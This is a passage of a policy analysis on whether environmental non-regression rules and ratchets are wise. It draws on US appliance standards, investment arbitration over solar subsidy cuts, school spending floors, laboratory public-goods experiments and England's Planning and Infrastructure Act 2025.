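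Some companies that would benefit from cheaper compliance also have doubts about rollbacks. E&E News' *DOE efficiency rollbacks could trigger cheap imports, manufacturers say* reports that US manufacturers were among those who warned of a flood of cheap foreign products. In August 2026, 15 industry groups supported the new internal rules but, according to Facilities Dive, asked that the easier procedure for deregulation "not apply retroactively to standards already finalized", because their members had already invested in product lines and tooling. Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reports that efficiency advocates object to the new rules, saying they would sacrifice potential savings.

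The manufacturers' request points to sunk costs, which the model left out. Repealing a standard does not recover the money a company has already spent redesigning its products, so keeping a mistaken standard costs less than adopting it did. The main loss from lock-in is then the continuing extra cost of making and installing the more efficient product. The Congressional Research Service notes that consumers and firms might continue to choose the same mix of appliances after a standard is revoked, in which case repeal would have no effect on energy use.

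Legal Planet also argues that manufacturers have more reason to look for cheaper ways of meeting a standard if they know they can't get it relaxed by lobbying. The clause may therefore help correct one kind of mistake, a standard that costs too much at first. It doesn't help people who use an appliance so little that the energy savings will never cover the cost.

Supporters of the standards also point to large savings, but these figures are mostly forecasts too. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, estimated in June 2026 that future updates would save each household $160 a year and businesses $15 billion a year between 2030 and 2050. The estimate assumes that the department sets the strictest feasible standard in 49 product categories, and it leaves out the costs to manufacturers. It also covers only the effect of further tightening, so it is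 little help in judging the benefit of a ban on loosening. The project's *Air Cleaners Proposed Rollback Comments* are more relevant to that question, because they argue that removing the standards for air cleaners would leave consumers using more energy and spending more money.

Under the model, the clause is worth having if the department would often repeal good standards and seldom needs to repeal bad ones. The events of 2025 and 2026 support the first condition, because the department tried to undo many standards at once, partly for reasons unrelated to their performance. There is much less evidence on the second condition. Current law doesn't require the department to go back and measure what a standard actually cost and saved, so mistakes could go unnoticed as well as uncorrected.

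### When repeal is allowed but expensive

Under an investment treaty, a government can repeal a law but may have to compensate foreign investors who lose money as a result. Its parliament cannot override the treaty the way Congress can override the appliance clause.

Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic all subsidised renewable electricity, often through a feed-in tariff, which guarantees producers a price for the power they sell. In 2005, the Czech scheme's designers assumed that solar panels would generate 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2010. The panels generated 616 that year, about 40 times as much, and 2,182 in 2011, mainly because the price of solar panels collapsed while the subsidy did not. Consumers' electricity bills rose sharply, and the government reduced the support.

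Italy also cut its support to limit the rise in electricity prices. Spain cut its tariffs during an economic crisis, while trying to avoid defaulting on its public debt. Investors took all three countries to arbitration. By January 2023, when Mitchell and Munro published their study of non-regression clauses, tribunals had issued more than two dozen awards in these cases.

The investors relied mainly on the guarantee of "fair and equitable treatment" found in most investment treaties. Tribunals have disagreed about this vague phrase, but they usually began by asking what the investor could legitimately have expected. If officials had made a clear and specific promise that the scheme would not change, tribunals typically protected it. Some held that a state must compensate investors for breaking such a promise even if it had a good reason, while others thought the state's right to regulate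 could prevail.

Most tribunals did not treat a subsidy as a promise merely because it was in a statute. Without a specific promise, a state breached the treaty only if the change was irrational, arbitrary or disproportionate, or if it destroyed the scheme for certain investments. Several tribunals rejected investors' claims on this basis, accepting that a government could reasonably cut a subsidy to rescue public finances, protect consumers from rising prices or correct faulty modelling. Some tribunals that did find a breach compensated investors only for the part of the loss that exceeded what was reasonable.

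These tribunals in effect applied a justification test. A government could correct a mistake without paying if it did so proportionately and had not promised otherwise. The protection was imperfect because a government could not know in advance which tribunal it would face or how that tribunal would read the treaty.

### What a non-regression clause could add to the bill

Mitchell and Munro argue that a non-regression clause could remove this defence, because a government's reasons are mostly irrelevant under such clauses. The faulty Czech forecast would then be no excuse. The reference level is the law itself, not the amount of solar power it was supposed to produce.

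Even if a treaty doesn't let investors sue under its non-regression clause directly, an investor could cite the clause to support a claim that the state breached fair and equitable treatment. The clause would be some evidence that the investor had expected the law to stay as it was, although Mitchell and Munro doubt that such a general clause would be enough without more specific assurances. It would also affect whether the tribunal considered the state's measure reasonable. Tribunals try to read the parts of a treaty consistently, so if one article prohibits a measure, a tribunal would find it difficult to hold under another that the measure was a legitimate use of the state's power to regulate. Canada and the EU have said explicitly that the right to regulate under their trade agreement does not override their promise not to lower environmental protection to encourage trade or investment.

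As a result, the state could owe much more compensation. Suppose a cut costs a solar investor €10 million, and a tribunal thinks a cut costing the investor €7 million would have been reasonable. Under the more lenient approach to fair and equitable treatment, the state owes €3 million. If the tribunal finds the whole cut reasonable, the state owes nothing. But if a non-regression clause makes every cut unjustifiable, the state owes the full €10 million in both cases.

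Requiring a state to compensate investors in full when it repeals a subsidy comes close to banning the repeal. Investors lose roughly what the state or its electricity consumers save, so compensating all of them in full would cancel the benefit. In practice, only foreign investors covered by a suitable treaty could claim, and the state would still save on the rest. Other environmental laws are different. If a government repeals a costly pollution limit, the firms that save money may far outnumber those that had invested because of the limit, and the government could compensate those investors at a modest cost.

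There is a case for making governments compensate investors, who cannot move a solar farm to another country when the subsidy falls. If states could cut support whenever they regretted it, investors would demand a higher price the next time, and consumers would pay for that as well. This is a stronger reason to compensate investors for broken promises than for changes they should have foreseen, and the reasonableness test was a way to separate the two.

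An investor would still have to show that the weakening encouraged investment. This would be fairly easy for Ontario's repeal of its emissions trading scheme, which the provincial government openly defended as a way to create jobs and let businesses grow. It would be harder for Spain, because the investor would have to argue that lower subsidies improved the public finances, that this stabilised the economy, and that a stable economy attracted investors. Mitchell and Munro think that most clauses are broad enough to allow such intermediate steps, but that each step makes the claim harder to prove. A few treaties make it harder still by covering only cases where attracting investment was the sole intention.

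None of the Spanish, Italian or Czech awards rested on a non-regression clause. The investors sued under older treaties, such as the Energy Charter Treaty, that probably had no such clause. No direct claim under such a clause was on record by January 2023, so the liability that Mitchell and Munro describe was a prediction about how tribunals would reason. The prediction is plausible because the clauses are now common and disputes over weakened environmental laws are frequent. An investor could bring such a claim under, for example, a treaty between Japan, South Korea and China.

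However, governments had begun to use the clauses in disputes with one another. The EU challenged Ukraine's ban on timber exports, saying Ukraine could protect its forests with measures that restricted trade less. Ukraine replied that replacing the ban with a milder measure would breach the non-regression clause in its agreement with the EU. On that argument, a state could keep a badly designed measure in force by pointing to its promise never to weaken it. The arbitration panel accepted that the clause could be relevant to interpreting the rest of the agreement, but decided the matter on other grounds.

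## Do these rules discourage experiments and ambition?

In the two-period model, a government facing a ratchet rejects some measures that it would try if it could withdraw them later. It is hard to tell whether real governments do this, because policies that nobody adopts leave few records. Auditors have asked American school officials what the rule stopped them from doing, and economists have compared people's behavior in laboratory games with and without a ratchet.

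### A spending floor in American schools

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act entitles American children with disabilities to a free and appropriate education. The federal government covers about 16 per cent of spending on special education, and states and school districts pay the rest. To receive the federal money, a district must generally spend at least as much on special education as it did the year before, a ratchet known as "maintenance of effort".

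Districts can choose whether to count their spending in total or per pupil, and with or without state money. Five exceptions also let them spend less, including when staff leave voluntarily or enrolment falls. If a district falls short and no exception applies, the state must repay the shortfall to the federal government, up to the size of the district's federal grant. The largest federal school programme, for disadvantaged pupils, requires only 90 per cent of the previous year's spending, and the education department can waive that requirement after a natural disaster or a collapse in a district's finances.

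The most detailed evidence on the special education rule is in *Special Education* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials in the District of Columbia and every state except Hawaii, which is a single school district and exempt from the rule. They also followed up with 103 districts that had said in 2011 they expected trouble meeting the requirement, and 87 replied.

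Some officials said that the rule discouraged pilots. For example, a district that normally spends $10 million a year on special education might add a one-year pilot costing $200,000 (the figures are invented). Its minimum for the next year would then be $10.2 million. If the pilot failed, the district could drop it, but would have to spend the $200,000 on other special education. Otherwise the state would owe the federal government $200,000, and if the state passed the bill on, the district would save nothing by ending the pilot.

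A Michigan official said a district could not try innovations such as new technology or co-teaching (where a general teacher and a special education teacher share a class) and then abandon them without risking a breach. A Texas district rejected its own special education director's recommendation to expand a sports programme for children with disabilities because it did not want to commit itself to higher costs while its future budgets were uncertain. Another official wrote that the rule held back innovation "for fear of adding to the spending base".

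The rule is milder than the ratchet in the model because it locks in the level of spending but lets the district change the programme. The district loses the difference between what $200,000 achieves in special education and what it would have achieved elsewhere in the budget. If costs are rising anyway, the district may lose nothing. With normal growth of 2 per cent a year, the district in the example would have spent $10.2 million in the second year even without the pilot. Some officials told GAO that rising costs had made the rule easier to meet.

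The chill should therefore be worst in shrinking districts. The nationally representative 2011 survey fits this. Districts that expected trouble had lost an average of 2.4 per cent of their pupils over the previous year, while the others had gained 1.5 per cent.

### When a saving counts as a breach

The rule also penalises districts that find a cheaper way to provide the same service. A New Jersey district fell below its minimum after it arranged to share a special education director with a neighbour. A Michigan district that could not hire a psychologist used a contractor, who turned out to cost less, and then struggled to meet the requirement. In another Michigan district, the only special education teacher opted out of the health insurance plan after the state capped employers' contributions. This reduced spending by about $10,000 and put the district below its minimum. The district avoided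 a penalty only because Michigan tests compliance for groups of districts together.

Of the 48 districts that reported missing the target or struggling to meet it, 17 blamed efficiencies in services to pupils, 14 blamed efficiencies in administration, and 15 blamed state changes to pay or benefits. A Wisconsin official said that after a state law reduced contributions to teachers' benefits, the district had to find other things to buy for special education, whether or not it needed them.

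A disability advocate told the auditors that districts should put any savings back into special education. This is reasonable where pupils have unmet needs, and the rule then does what its supporters want. But because the rule uses spending as a proxy for service, it treats a district that provides the same service for less money as having made a cut. Districts have little reason to look for savings if they can't spend them on anything else.

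The rule can also lead districts to cut spending on other pupils. Of the 87 districts, 44 reduced spending on general education at least once between the school years 2011–12 and 2013–14. Twenty-one of them named the rule as one of several reasons, and one more called it the main reason. The cuts often affected teachers and support staff, classroom materials and technology.

When revenue falls, a floor under one part of the budget moves the cuts to other parts, which is a different cost from chill. Congress presumably intended some of that shift. But the floor does not fully protect the children it is meant for. By 2012–13, 61 per cent of special education pupils spent at least four-fifths of the school day in general classrooms, where they faced the same cuts as everyone else.

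### What the audit can support

States reported that fewer than 1 per cent of districts missed the rule's target in 2012–13, and the shortfalls they could quantify totalled about $877,000 nationwide. Even among the 87 districts that had expected trouble, only seven said they had missed the target in any of three years. High compliance suggests that the rule is not too burdensome, but it is little evidence of whether the rule discourages experiments, because a district that avoids pilots will also find it easier to comply.

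Advocates and officials generally agreed that the rule protects special education funding. One official thought services for children with disabilities would shrink without it. Others considered it secondary, because each child has an individual education plan and the district must by law provide everything in it. An advocate replied that districts often write the plans to fit the money available, so a minimum level of funding also protects the plans. Most of the 87 districts said the rule had a negative effect or no effect on services for children with disabilities.

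The auditors chose these districts because they had expected problems, so their answers do not represent the country. The answers are also opinions from people who would have more freedom if Congress relaxed the rule. The Texas sports programme is stronger evidence because it involved an actual decision, but one case can't show how often districts hold back. A comparison with school programmes under the 90 per cent rule would be more informative than another survey.

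The auditors suggested that Congress let districts make one-time spending increases without raising their minimum, which would remove the penalty on pilot projects. Another option was to relax the requirement to match other school programmes. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Holding back to avoid a higher target

Economists have long studied a similar problem in factories, called the ratchet effect. If planners respond to a good year by raising the next year's target, a manager has a reason to produce less than the factory could. The idea goes back to Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers.

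*The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) cites a more recent case from Japan, where a regulation required televisions sold in a target year to be at least as energy-efficient as the most efficient model sold in an earlier base year. Amano and Ohashi (2018) found that manufacturers held back the efficiency of their products so they could keep selling less efficient ones. Unlike the school survey, this study used data on what the firms did. But the firms had a commercial interest in a lax standard, and a legislature may not share that interest.

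### What people do in the laboratory

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains a ratchet. Each country chooses its own target for limiting emissions, and each new target is supposed to go beyond the last. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested a simplified version of this rule on 368 people in groups of four.

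The game had five rounds. In each round, every participant received 100 units of play money, later converted into euros, and decided how much to put into a common fund. Each unit in the fund paid half a unit to every member of the group, so giving a unit cost the giver half a unit but produced two units for the group as a whole. The group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each person earned the most by giving nothing and sharing in what the others gave.

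In some groups, people could change their contributions freely from one round to the next. In others, a ratchet rule meant nobody could give less than in the previous round. The researchers also had some groups make one decision per round and others make five, adding to their contributions each time. The table gives the average contribution per person, out of 100.

| Rule | First round | Last round | All rounds |
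|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per round, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision per round, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions per round, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions per round, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

With one decision per round, the ratchet cut first-round contributions by more than half. It also prevented the usual decline, and by the last round groups with a ratchet were giving three times as much as the others. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the overall averages of 28.7 and 31.5 do not differ significantly. The comparison includes only 44 groups, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

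This happens because many people are willing to give as long as others do too. Without a ratchet, someone who gives 60 and sees the others give 10 can cut back in the next round, and people readily did. Those who had given more than the rest of their group reduced their next contribution by 17.2 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Under a ratchet nobody can cut back, so people started low to avoid being exploited until the end of the game.

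Gallier and colleagues also simulated groups in which half the members never give and the other half respond to what the others do. In the simulation, the ratchet's break-even point was first-round contributions at 41 per cent of their level without it. In the experiment, first-round contributions were at 45 per cent of that level, which is consistent with the near tie in the averages.

By the end, the groups with a ratchet were contributing so much more than the others that one more round at the same levels would have given them the higher total. A longer game might therefore favour the ratchet, but people might also start lower still if they knew their first contribution would bind them for longer.

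Letting people make five decisions per round nearly doubled contributions with or without the ratchet, a much larger effect than that of the ratchet itself. People could start with a small amount, see what the others gave and then add more. Even in the groups without a ratchet, they could not take anything back within a round. Irreversible steps seem to do less harm when they are small and people can see how others respond before taking the next one, much as with the pilot in the model.

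Older experiments fit this interpretation. Gallier and Sturm describe two, by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001), in which people could revise their pledges continuously while seeing information about the others' pledges. They contributed more when they could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them.

### A worse result, and a possible remedy

In their own experiment, with 340 people in Magdeburg, Gallier and Sturm found that a ratchet reduced cooperation overall. They measured cooperation on a scale where 0 is the contribution that is best for a selfish individual and 100 is the one that is best for the group. Cooperation averaged 40 per cent without a ratchet, 22 per cent with one, and 20 per cent with a stricter ratchet that required contributions to rise every round.

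The payoffs differed from those in the 2024 game, and participants played the five-round game five times, so they could learn from experience. Under the ordinary ratchet, people who had given more than the rest of their group in one game gave about 7 percentage points less in the next game than other participants, after adjusting for how much each had given before. Without a ratchet, the difference was less than 1 point. This supports the view that people feared being exploited, although the effect faded in the later games.

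In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that fear. Before the first round, each group member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. The ratchet applied from the second round on. Proposing a high minimum was safe because it took effect only if everyone else proposed at least as much.

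When the minimum was binding, cooperation averaged 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the ratchet alone. Merely recommending the minimum did not significantly improve cooperation overall. The recommendation seemed to help in the first game, but people gave less after they saw others ignoring it. Only 18 groups played this version, so we can't rule out a moderate benefit.

Alt and colleagues concede that a binding minimum would be very hard to impose on sovereign states. It may be more practical within a country, where a national parliament can bind its regions or school districts at once. Their experiment is only partly independent confirmation of the ratchet's harm, because they reused 57 groups from Gallier and Sturm's study. In their new sessions alone, the groups with a ratchet again gave less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

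### Where the starting level comes from

The ratchet did badly in these experiments because people chose low starting levels. *Ratchet up or down?* (Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment that included a high starting level. In it, 139 members of United Nations youth associations from 51 countries each made a single decision about a common fund. The fund began empty for some participants, while for others it already contained 40 per cent of everyone's money, and they could add to it or take their share back.

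Only about 10 per cent of the second group took anything out. Their average total contribution, including the tokens already in the fund, was 13.8 tokens, compared with 7.0 when the fund started empty. They added fewer new tokens, 4.6 instead of 7.0, but they had fewer left to give. In both versions, people gave about a third of what they had.

A high starting level can therefore support cooperation, and in this case it did so without any ban on going back. That is encouraging for people who want high standards, but it weakens the case for a ratchet, since few participants wanted to undo what was already there. The experiment does not show how a group would reach a high level by itself, because the experimenters had put the money in the fund. It also cannot show whether the high level would have lasted, because participants made only one decision. In the ratchet experiments, by contrast,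 people chose their own starting level and knew that it would bind them. A legislature that adds a ratchet to laws that are already strict avoids the problem of a low start, though it may still hesitate to make those laws stricter.

### A warning from diplomats

Some governments expect these rules to discourage experiments and ambition in environmental law. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to consider whether the world needed a Global Pact for the Environment, a treaty that would combine the main principles of environmental law in one text. *Summary of the First Substantive Session* (Doran, Bullon-Cassis and Jones, 2019) reports that when the talks opened in Nairobi in January 2019, several delegations, including the EU and South Africa, warned against any outcome that weakened existing environmental protection.

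Mitchell and Munro report that New Zealand and Canada feared a non-regression clause in the Global Pact for the Environment could lead states to set lower standards. China and Colombia asked for more clarity about what such a clause would mean. The last session on the pact ended in May 2019, and Chabason and Hege (2019) write in *Failure of the Global Pact for the Environment* that the pact did not achieve the success its promoters had expected. New Zealand and Canada's warning about lower standards therefore remains a prediction.

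Diplomats have a reason to exaggerate this risk, since it is a respectable argument against an obligation they may dislike anyway. Canada had reportedly opposed a non-regression principle at the Rio+20 conference too. New Zealand's objection is harder to dismiss as a pretext, because the country did not object to ratchets in general. In the Paris Agreement negotiations, it had argued that every country should be obliged to increase its ambition over time. One relevant difference is that the Paris ratchet applies to a single national target, while a general non-regression clause could apply to every environmental law a country has.

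Researchers could test the prediction by comparing the environmental standards that states set before and after they accepted non-regression clauses in investment agreements. Those clauses are narrower than the one proposed for the pact, so a broader clause might discourage states from setting ambitious standards even if the study found no such effect.

### From students to legislatures

The participants in the 2024 experiment were students who earned about €13 for an hour's work. The experiment still has an advantage over the school audit, because the researchers could vary the rule while keeping everything else the same, and they recorded what people did instead of what they thought. The more serious doubts are about how the game differs from lawmaking.

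Players in the games knew exactly what the common fund was worth, but they risked others not contributing. A parliament that sets an efficiency standard for refrigerators risks the standard itself turning out to be bad. The experiments are therefore more relevant to climate treaties, where countries can free-ride on one another, than to domestic law. The school districts are a closer comparison for domestic law, although the evidence about them is weaker.

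The laboratory software also enforced the ratchet perfectly, but countries can leave a treaty or ignore it. Alt and colleagues report that by the 2021 climate conference, more than half of the updated national targets under the Paris Agreement did not meet the requirement to go beyond the previous target. A government that expects such weak enforcement has less reason to set a low first target, so the experiments may overstate how much a treaty like this discourages ambition. Gallier and Sturm add that people may behave differently under rules they have chosen themselves, and that real negotiators can talk to one another and represent countries with very different circumstances.

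Participants also had to live with their own commitments, because the person who chose a contribution in the first round was still playing in the fifth. But a government that expects to lose an election may pass stricter laws under a ratchet than it otherwise would, because its successor will have to keep them. The US energy department's strict air-conditioner standard, for example, survived a change of president because the law forbade the department to weaken it. A ratchet can encourage ambition in a government's last months, but it also gives that government a reason to finish rules quickly, before anyone has had much time to check them.

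## Can environmental law adapt if protections may never be weakened?

A standard can become unsuitable even if the forecasts behind it were sound, because nature changes. A law might protect a river for its salmon, and climate change might then make the water too warm for them to survive. The legislature may want to spend its money on a colder river further north instead. A strict ratchet would prevent it from relaxing the standard on the first river, even if doing so allowed better protection of the second.

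### When the protected state of nature disappears

The rules under the US Clean Water Act come close to banning any weakening of protections. Each state must protect every use that its waters have supported since 28 November 1975, such as swimming or trout fishing. A river that recovered enough to support trout in 1990 must stay clean enough for trout. Doremus (2010), in *Adapting to Climate Change with Law That Bends Without Breaking*, considers this sensible for pollution from factories, farms and logging. But warmer air also heats rivers, which lowers their oxygen levels, and officials can't prevent that by ordering factories to cool their discharge.

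A standard that nobody can meet may put the whole law at risk, because a legislature that can't relax a rule slightly may abolish it altogether. In the delta where California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet, salinity standards limit how much water two large projects may pump out. Rising seas and weaker river flows will make those standards harder to meet. The pumps help supply water to more than half of California's population, and Doremus warns that a ruling that sharply reduced pumping would endanger the environmental laws as much as the water supply.

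Rigid law has also achieved a great deal. The US Endangered Species Act covers almost every species in danger of extinction, however obscure, and by 2010 the committee that can grant exemptions had granted only one. Doremus reports far fewer extinctions than experts would have expected without the act, and attributes much of this to its rigidity. Doremus has little doubt that the fairy shrimp would have lost out if officials had only been required to weigh protecting a species against building a dam. But a warming climate will make it impossible to save every species, and a duty to save them all doesn't help officials choose which ones to save.

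### Who decides how far the baseline should move?

One remedy is to update the reference level as the climate changes. Some scientists have proposed this for the EU's Water Framework Directive, which compares rivers and lakes with their undisturbed condition. Regulators would periodically revise the definition of that condition, so that countries would not have to restore a river to a state the climate no longer allows.

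It is hard to work out how much of an environmental change is due to climate change. If a river has warmed by 3 degrees, 2 because of climate change and 1 because landowners felled the trees that shaded it, the legal baseline for its temperature should rise by 2 degrees. But a thermometer measures only the total, and an agency under pressure from landowners can blame the climate for all 3 degrees so that nobody has to replant the trees.

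Relying on forecasts tempts agencies to permit too much. If an agency limits total warming and lets farms and factories cause whatever part of it climate change is not expected to, it can issue more permits by underestimating future climate change. The damage may be irreversible by the time the forecast proves wrong.

Agencies have already had some flexibility under "adaptive management", in which they monitor the results of a decision and revise it as they learn. Doremus quotes two other environmental lawyers, J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman, who found that in practice it had "descended into a vague promise of future adjustments", although the approach seems ideal for a changing climate.

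Doremus would still let baselines move, but only with safeguards that favour conservation. An agency would need clear and convincing evidence that the climate had caused the change. Conservation agencies would decide, not agencies that supply water or develop land, and courts would examine each relaxation closely. Anyone who gained from a lower standard would help pay for new wild land, because people who get relaxations for free will ask for too many.

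These proposals would make it slower and more expensive to relax an outdated standard. That drawback seems acceptable if agencies relax standards too readily, as Doremus believes. Doremus supports this belief with examples from American air and wildlife law, but not with a count of how often agencies have been too lax or too strict.

### When one protection blocks another

Climate change also brings environmental aims into conflict. Conservationists may want to move a species to a cooler region outside its historic range, but it could harm the species that already live there. A wind farm reduces emissions but may kill birds that a nearby reserve exists to protect. Removing an old dam lets fish migrate upstream but may drain a protected wetland that formed behind it.

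These conflicts can arise without a ratchet. A strict bird-protection law can stop a wind farm even if parliament is free to repeal it. Delays to clean energy caused by permits, impact studies and lawsuits are evidence against strict laws or slow procedures, but not necessarily against non-regression rules. A non-regression rule adds a further obstacle when the legislature tries to settle the conflict by changing the law.

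Strict laws often contain their own exceptions. England's Habitats Regulations protect the country's most important wildlife sites. Officials may normally approve a project only if it will not harm the site. They can approve a harmful project only if there is no alternative, there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and compensation elsewhere keeps the network of sites coherent. A wind farm could pass this test, but developers have to prove that each project meets it separately. In 2025 the British government proposed to deal with many projects together.

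### Pooled restoration in England

Under the government's Planning and Infrastructure Bill, developers could pay a levy instead of dealing with certain environmental harms themselves. Natural England, the public body responsible for wildlife, would pool the money and spend it under an environmental delivery plan for a whole area. The government argued that the existing system made housebuilders pay for expensive local measures that only kept nature as it was. According to its *Summary* (2025) of later amendments to the bill, planning work across a larger area would do more for nature and let building go ahead faster. The document gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

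The argument is most convincing for water pollution. New homes produce sewage, which adds nutrients to rivers and wetlands already overloaded by many other sources. Gideon Amos, a Liberal Democrat MP from Somerset, told the House of Commons that phosphate pollution in his county affected whole river catchments and that solutions for single sites were not enough. But he opposed using the same method for protected species, because a new habitat hundreds of miles away does not save a local population. Another MP replied, in the debate as reproduced by Westminster Brief, that area-wide licensing had worked for great crested newts.

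England has a mild non-regression duty. Under section 20 of the Environment Act 2021, a minister who introduces a bill containing environmental law must state either that, in their view, it will not reduce the level of protection in existing environmental law, or that they cannot say this but the government wants to proceed anyway. In forming that view, the minister may take into account that a different kind of law could protect the environment equally well. Parliament can pass the bill in either case.

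The housing secretary, Angela Rayner, made the first statement. She said the bill would "not have the effect of reducing the level of environmental protection", as quoted in a legal analysis on the UK Parliament's website.

The official watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, disagreed. Its chair, Glenys Stacey, called the provisions "a regression" in a letter to Rayner dated 2 May, *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025). She welcomed the bill's aim and saw much to commend in a joint approach to nutrient pollution, but wrote that improving the environment overall is not the same as protecting particular habitats and species by law.

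Her main objection was that the bill lowered the standard of certainty. Under the Habitats Regulations, officials must have no reasonable scientific doubt that a project will not harm the site. The bill required only that conservation measures be "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the harm.

Suppose a plan would destroy the habitat of 10 pairs of birds, with a 60 per cent chance of creating habitat for 12 pairs elsewhere and a 40 per cent chance of creating none. The gain is likely to outweigh the loss, if "likely" means more likely than not. But on average the plan creates habitat for only 7.2 pairs, an expected net loss of 2.8. With a 90 per cent chance of success, there would be an expected net gain of 0.8. Under the bill's explanatory notes, the secretary of state was to assume that Natural England would carry out every measure in full, which made the problem worse.

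The watchdog also pointed out that the bill set no deadline for the measures to work. A developer could damage a protected site, or in an extreme case destroy it, in return for work elsewhere, even if there was an alternative and no overriding public interest.

### From the bill to the Act

On 17 July 2025 the government proposed amendments that dealt with many of these points. For European sites, the table compares the law before the reform, the bill as introduced and the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law on 18 December.

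| | Habitats Regulations | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | No reasonable scientific doubt that the site will be unharmed | Measures are "likely" to outweigh the harm | Secretary of state considers that measures "will materially outweigh" the harm by the end of the plan |
| Work at another site instead | Only with no alternative and an overriding public interest | Allowed without those conditions | Allowed if Natural England considers that it would help the species or habitat more |
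| Timing and failure | Compensation should usually work before the harm occurs | No deadline, and back-up measures optional | Plan sets out the expected order of work and must include back-up measures |
| Date for judging the condition of nature | When the developer seeks permission | When the plan starts | When the plan starts |

The change from "likely" to "will" matters most. FTB Chambers' *Building a better bill*, a commentary by barristers, concludes that this change requires the secretary of state to be more certain. Natural England must also monitor its measures. If a plan still falls short, the secretary of state must act to make up the difference, but only as far as is proportionate, taking cost into account.

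In a second letter, on 17 July, the Office for Environmental Protection wrote that the amendments "substantially allay our concerns", but that the bill would still lower legal protection in some respects. The amendments did not address the issue in the last row of the table. A plan can last almost ten years, and a site may be recovering during that time. If a developer damages the site in the ninth year, a plan based on its condition in the first year may require too little repair.

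The House of Lords voted to go further and confine the plans to nutrient pollution, water management and air quality. The Commons rejected this on 13 November. In its briefing *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, urged peers to insist on this limit. It cited a report by the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, which wanted to restrict the plans to nutrient pollution until the government had assessed their wider effects. The Act contains no such restriction, and a plan may cover protected species as well as protected sites. But the government accepted a duty to make regulations on which ways of dealing with harm Natural England should prioritise.

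### Did the duty make a difference?

The duty could not block the reform, and it did not make ministers admit that protection would fall. In November a member of the Lords asked why the government had made the first statement when its own watchdog had found a regression. Baroness Taylor replied for the government in a written answer, *Planning* (2025), that the bill would "not reduce overall levels" of protection. Section 20 does not use the word "overall", but a minister can argue that its allowance for different kinds of law covers the same idea.

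The duty also leaves gaps. The minister may count protection that a bill gives the government power to provide, even if nobody ever uses the power. The statement covers only the bill as introduced, so ministers can weaken the law through a later amendment without making a new statement. In August 2023 the government tabled amendments to another bill that was already before the Lords. The next day, the Office for Environmental Protection called those amendments a regression too, in *Amendments to the Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill* (2023).

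The watchdog's advice seems to have improved the bill. The housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, told the Commons that the July amendments "directly addressed a range of issues" highlighted in the advice, and several of them follow its recommendations closely. But the bill had other critics. CIEEM's *Growing evidence that Planning and Infrastructure Bill amounts to regression* reports that a senior barrister, David Elvin, had also found that the bill took a "significantly laxer approach to protection". Environmental groups were lobbying too, so the government might have changed the bill even without the watchdog's advice.

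The watchdog gave its advice under a separate section of the Environment Act, which lets it advise on proposed changes to environmental law, so a country could have this kind of advice without a non-regression duty. The duty probably helped by giving critics an official claim to test, because a minister who has stated that protection will not fall has more to explain when an independent body says it will.

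An absolute non-regression rule would have stopped even the amended bill, because the watchdog still found that it lowered protection in some respects. The rule would also have stopped the plans for nutrient pollution, unless the government had rewritten them to meet the old standard. Whether stopping them would have been a loss depends on how well they work. The test for approving the plans took effect only in February 2026, and each plan has until its end date to succeed, so the results for wildlife will take years to appear.

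### Is it enough to allow exceptions?

Defenders of non-regression reply that the principle was not meant to freeze the law. Prieur would let governments take a recovered species off an endangered list, or lift a ban on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless. Under his proposal, the new rule must still contribute to protection and must not worsen pollution or biodiversity loss. He would also require the government to show this in an impact study, using indicators of the state of the environment.

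Both of Prieur's examples concern protection that nature no longer needs, whereas the salmon in a warming river still need cold water that the law can't provide. His general condition is more helpful here, because it would let a government relax a temperature limit that the climate had made unattainable, as long as it kept the rules on factory discharges and riverside trees. The change would make nothing worse, and officials could focus on rivers where salmon can still survive.

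Hungary's constitutional court allows environmental protections to be weakened when this is necessary and proportionate, but it interprets the permitted reasons narrowly. According to Sulyok, simplifying bureaucracy does not count as one. The court has struck down a law that let households drill wells without a permit and a decree that exempted a Formula 1 racetrack from noise limits. It has also stopped the privatisation of protected sites. Sulyok gives no example of a weakening that the court approved, so the commentary does not show how much room the court leaves for adaptation.

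The English reform would be a difficult case for such a court. The court would disregard one of the reform's purposes, which was to simplify procedures. The government could argue instead that pooled restoration does not weaken protection. The Hungarian court judges legal guarantees by how well they work in practice, which would help the government if it had good evidence that the old system was failing. But the court also objects to reforms that make protection harder for officials to enforce, and it could reasonably find that a site had lost a guarantee even if its species had gained elsewhere.

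A court that judges each measure separately can overlook benefits provided by another. If one law relaxes protection at a site and another pays for a larger habitat nearby, the court will see only a loss when it reviews the first law. Judging both together would allow the exchange, but it would also let a government excuse almost any cut by promising a benefit somewhere else.

The English Act takes a middle course. A plan must outweigh the harm to each species or habitat feature it identifies, so more newts in one place can make up for fewer in another, but not for a loss of bats. This suits a changing climate fairly well, because Natural England can pay for habitat where a species is likely to survive instead of where it lives now. The Act does not settle the conflict over the wind farm, since lower emissions would not count as a gain for the birds. A test like Hungary's might be better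 for that, if the court accepted climate protection as a constitutional objective.

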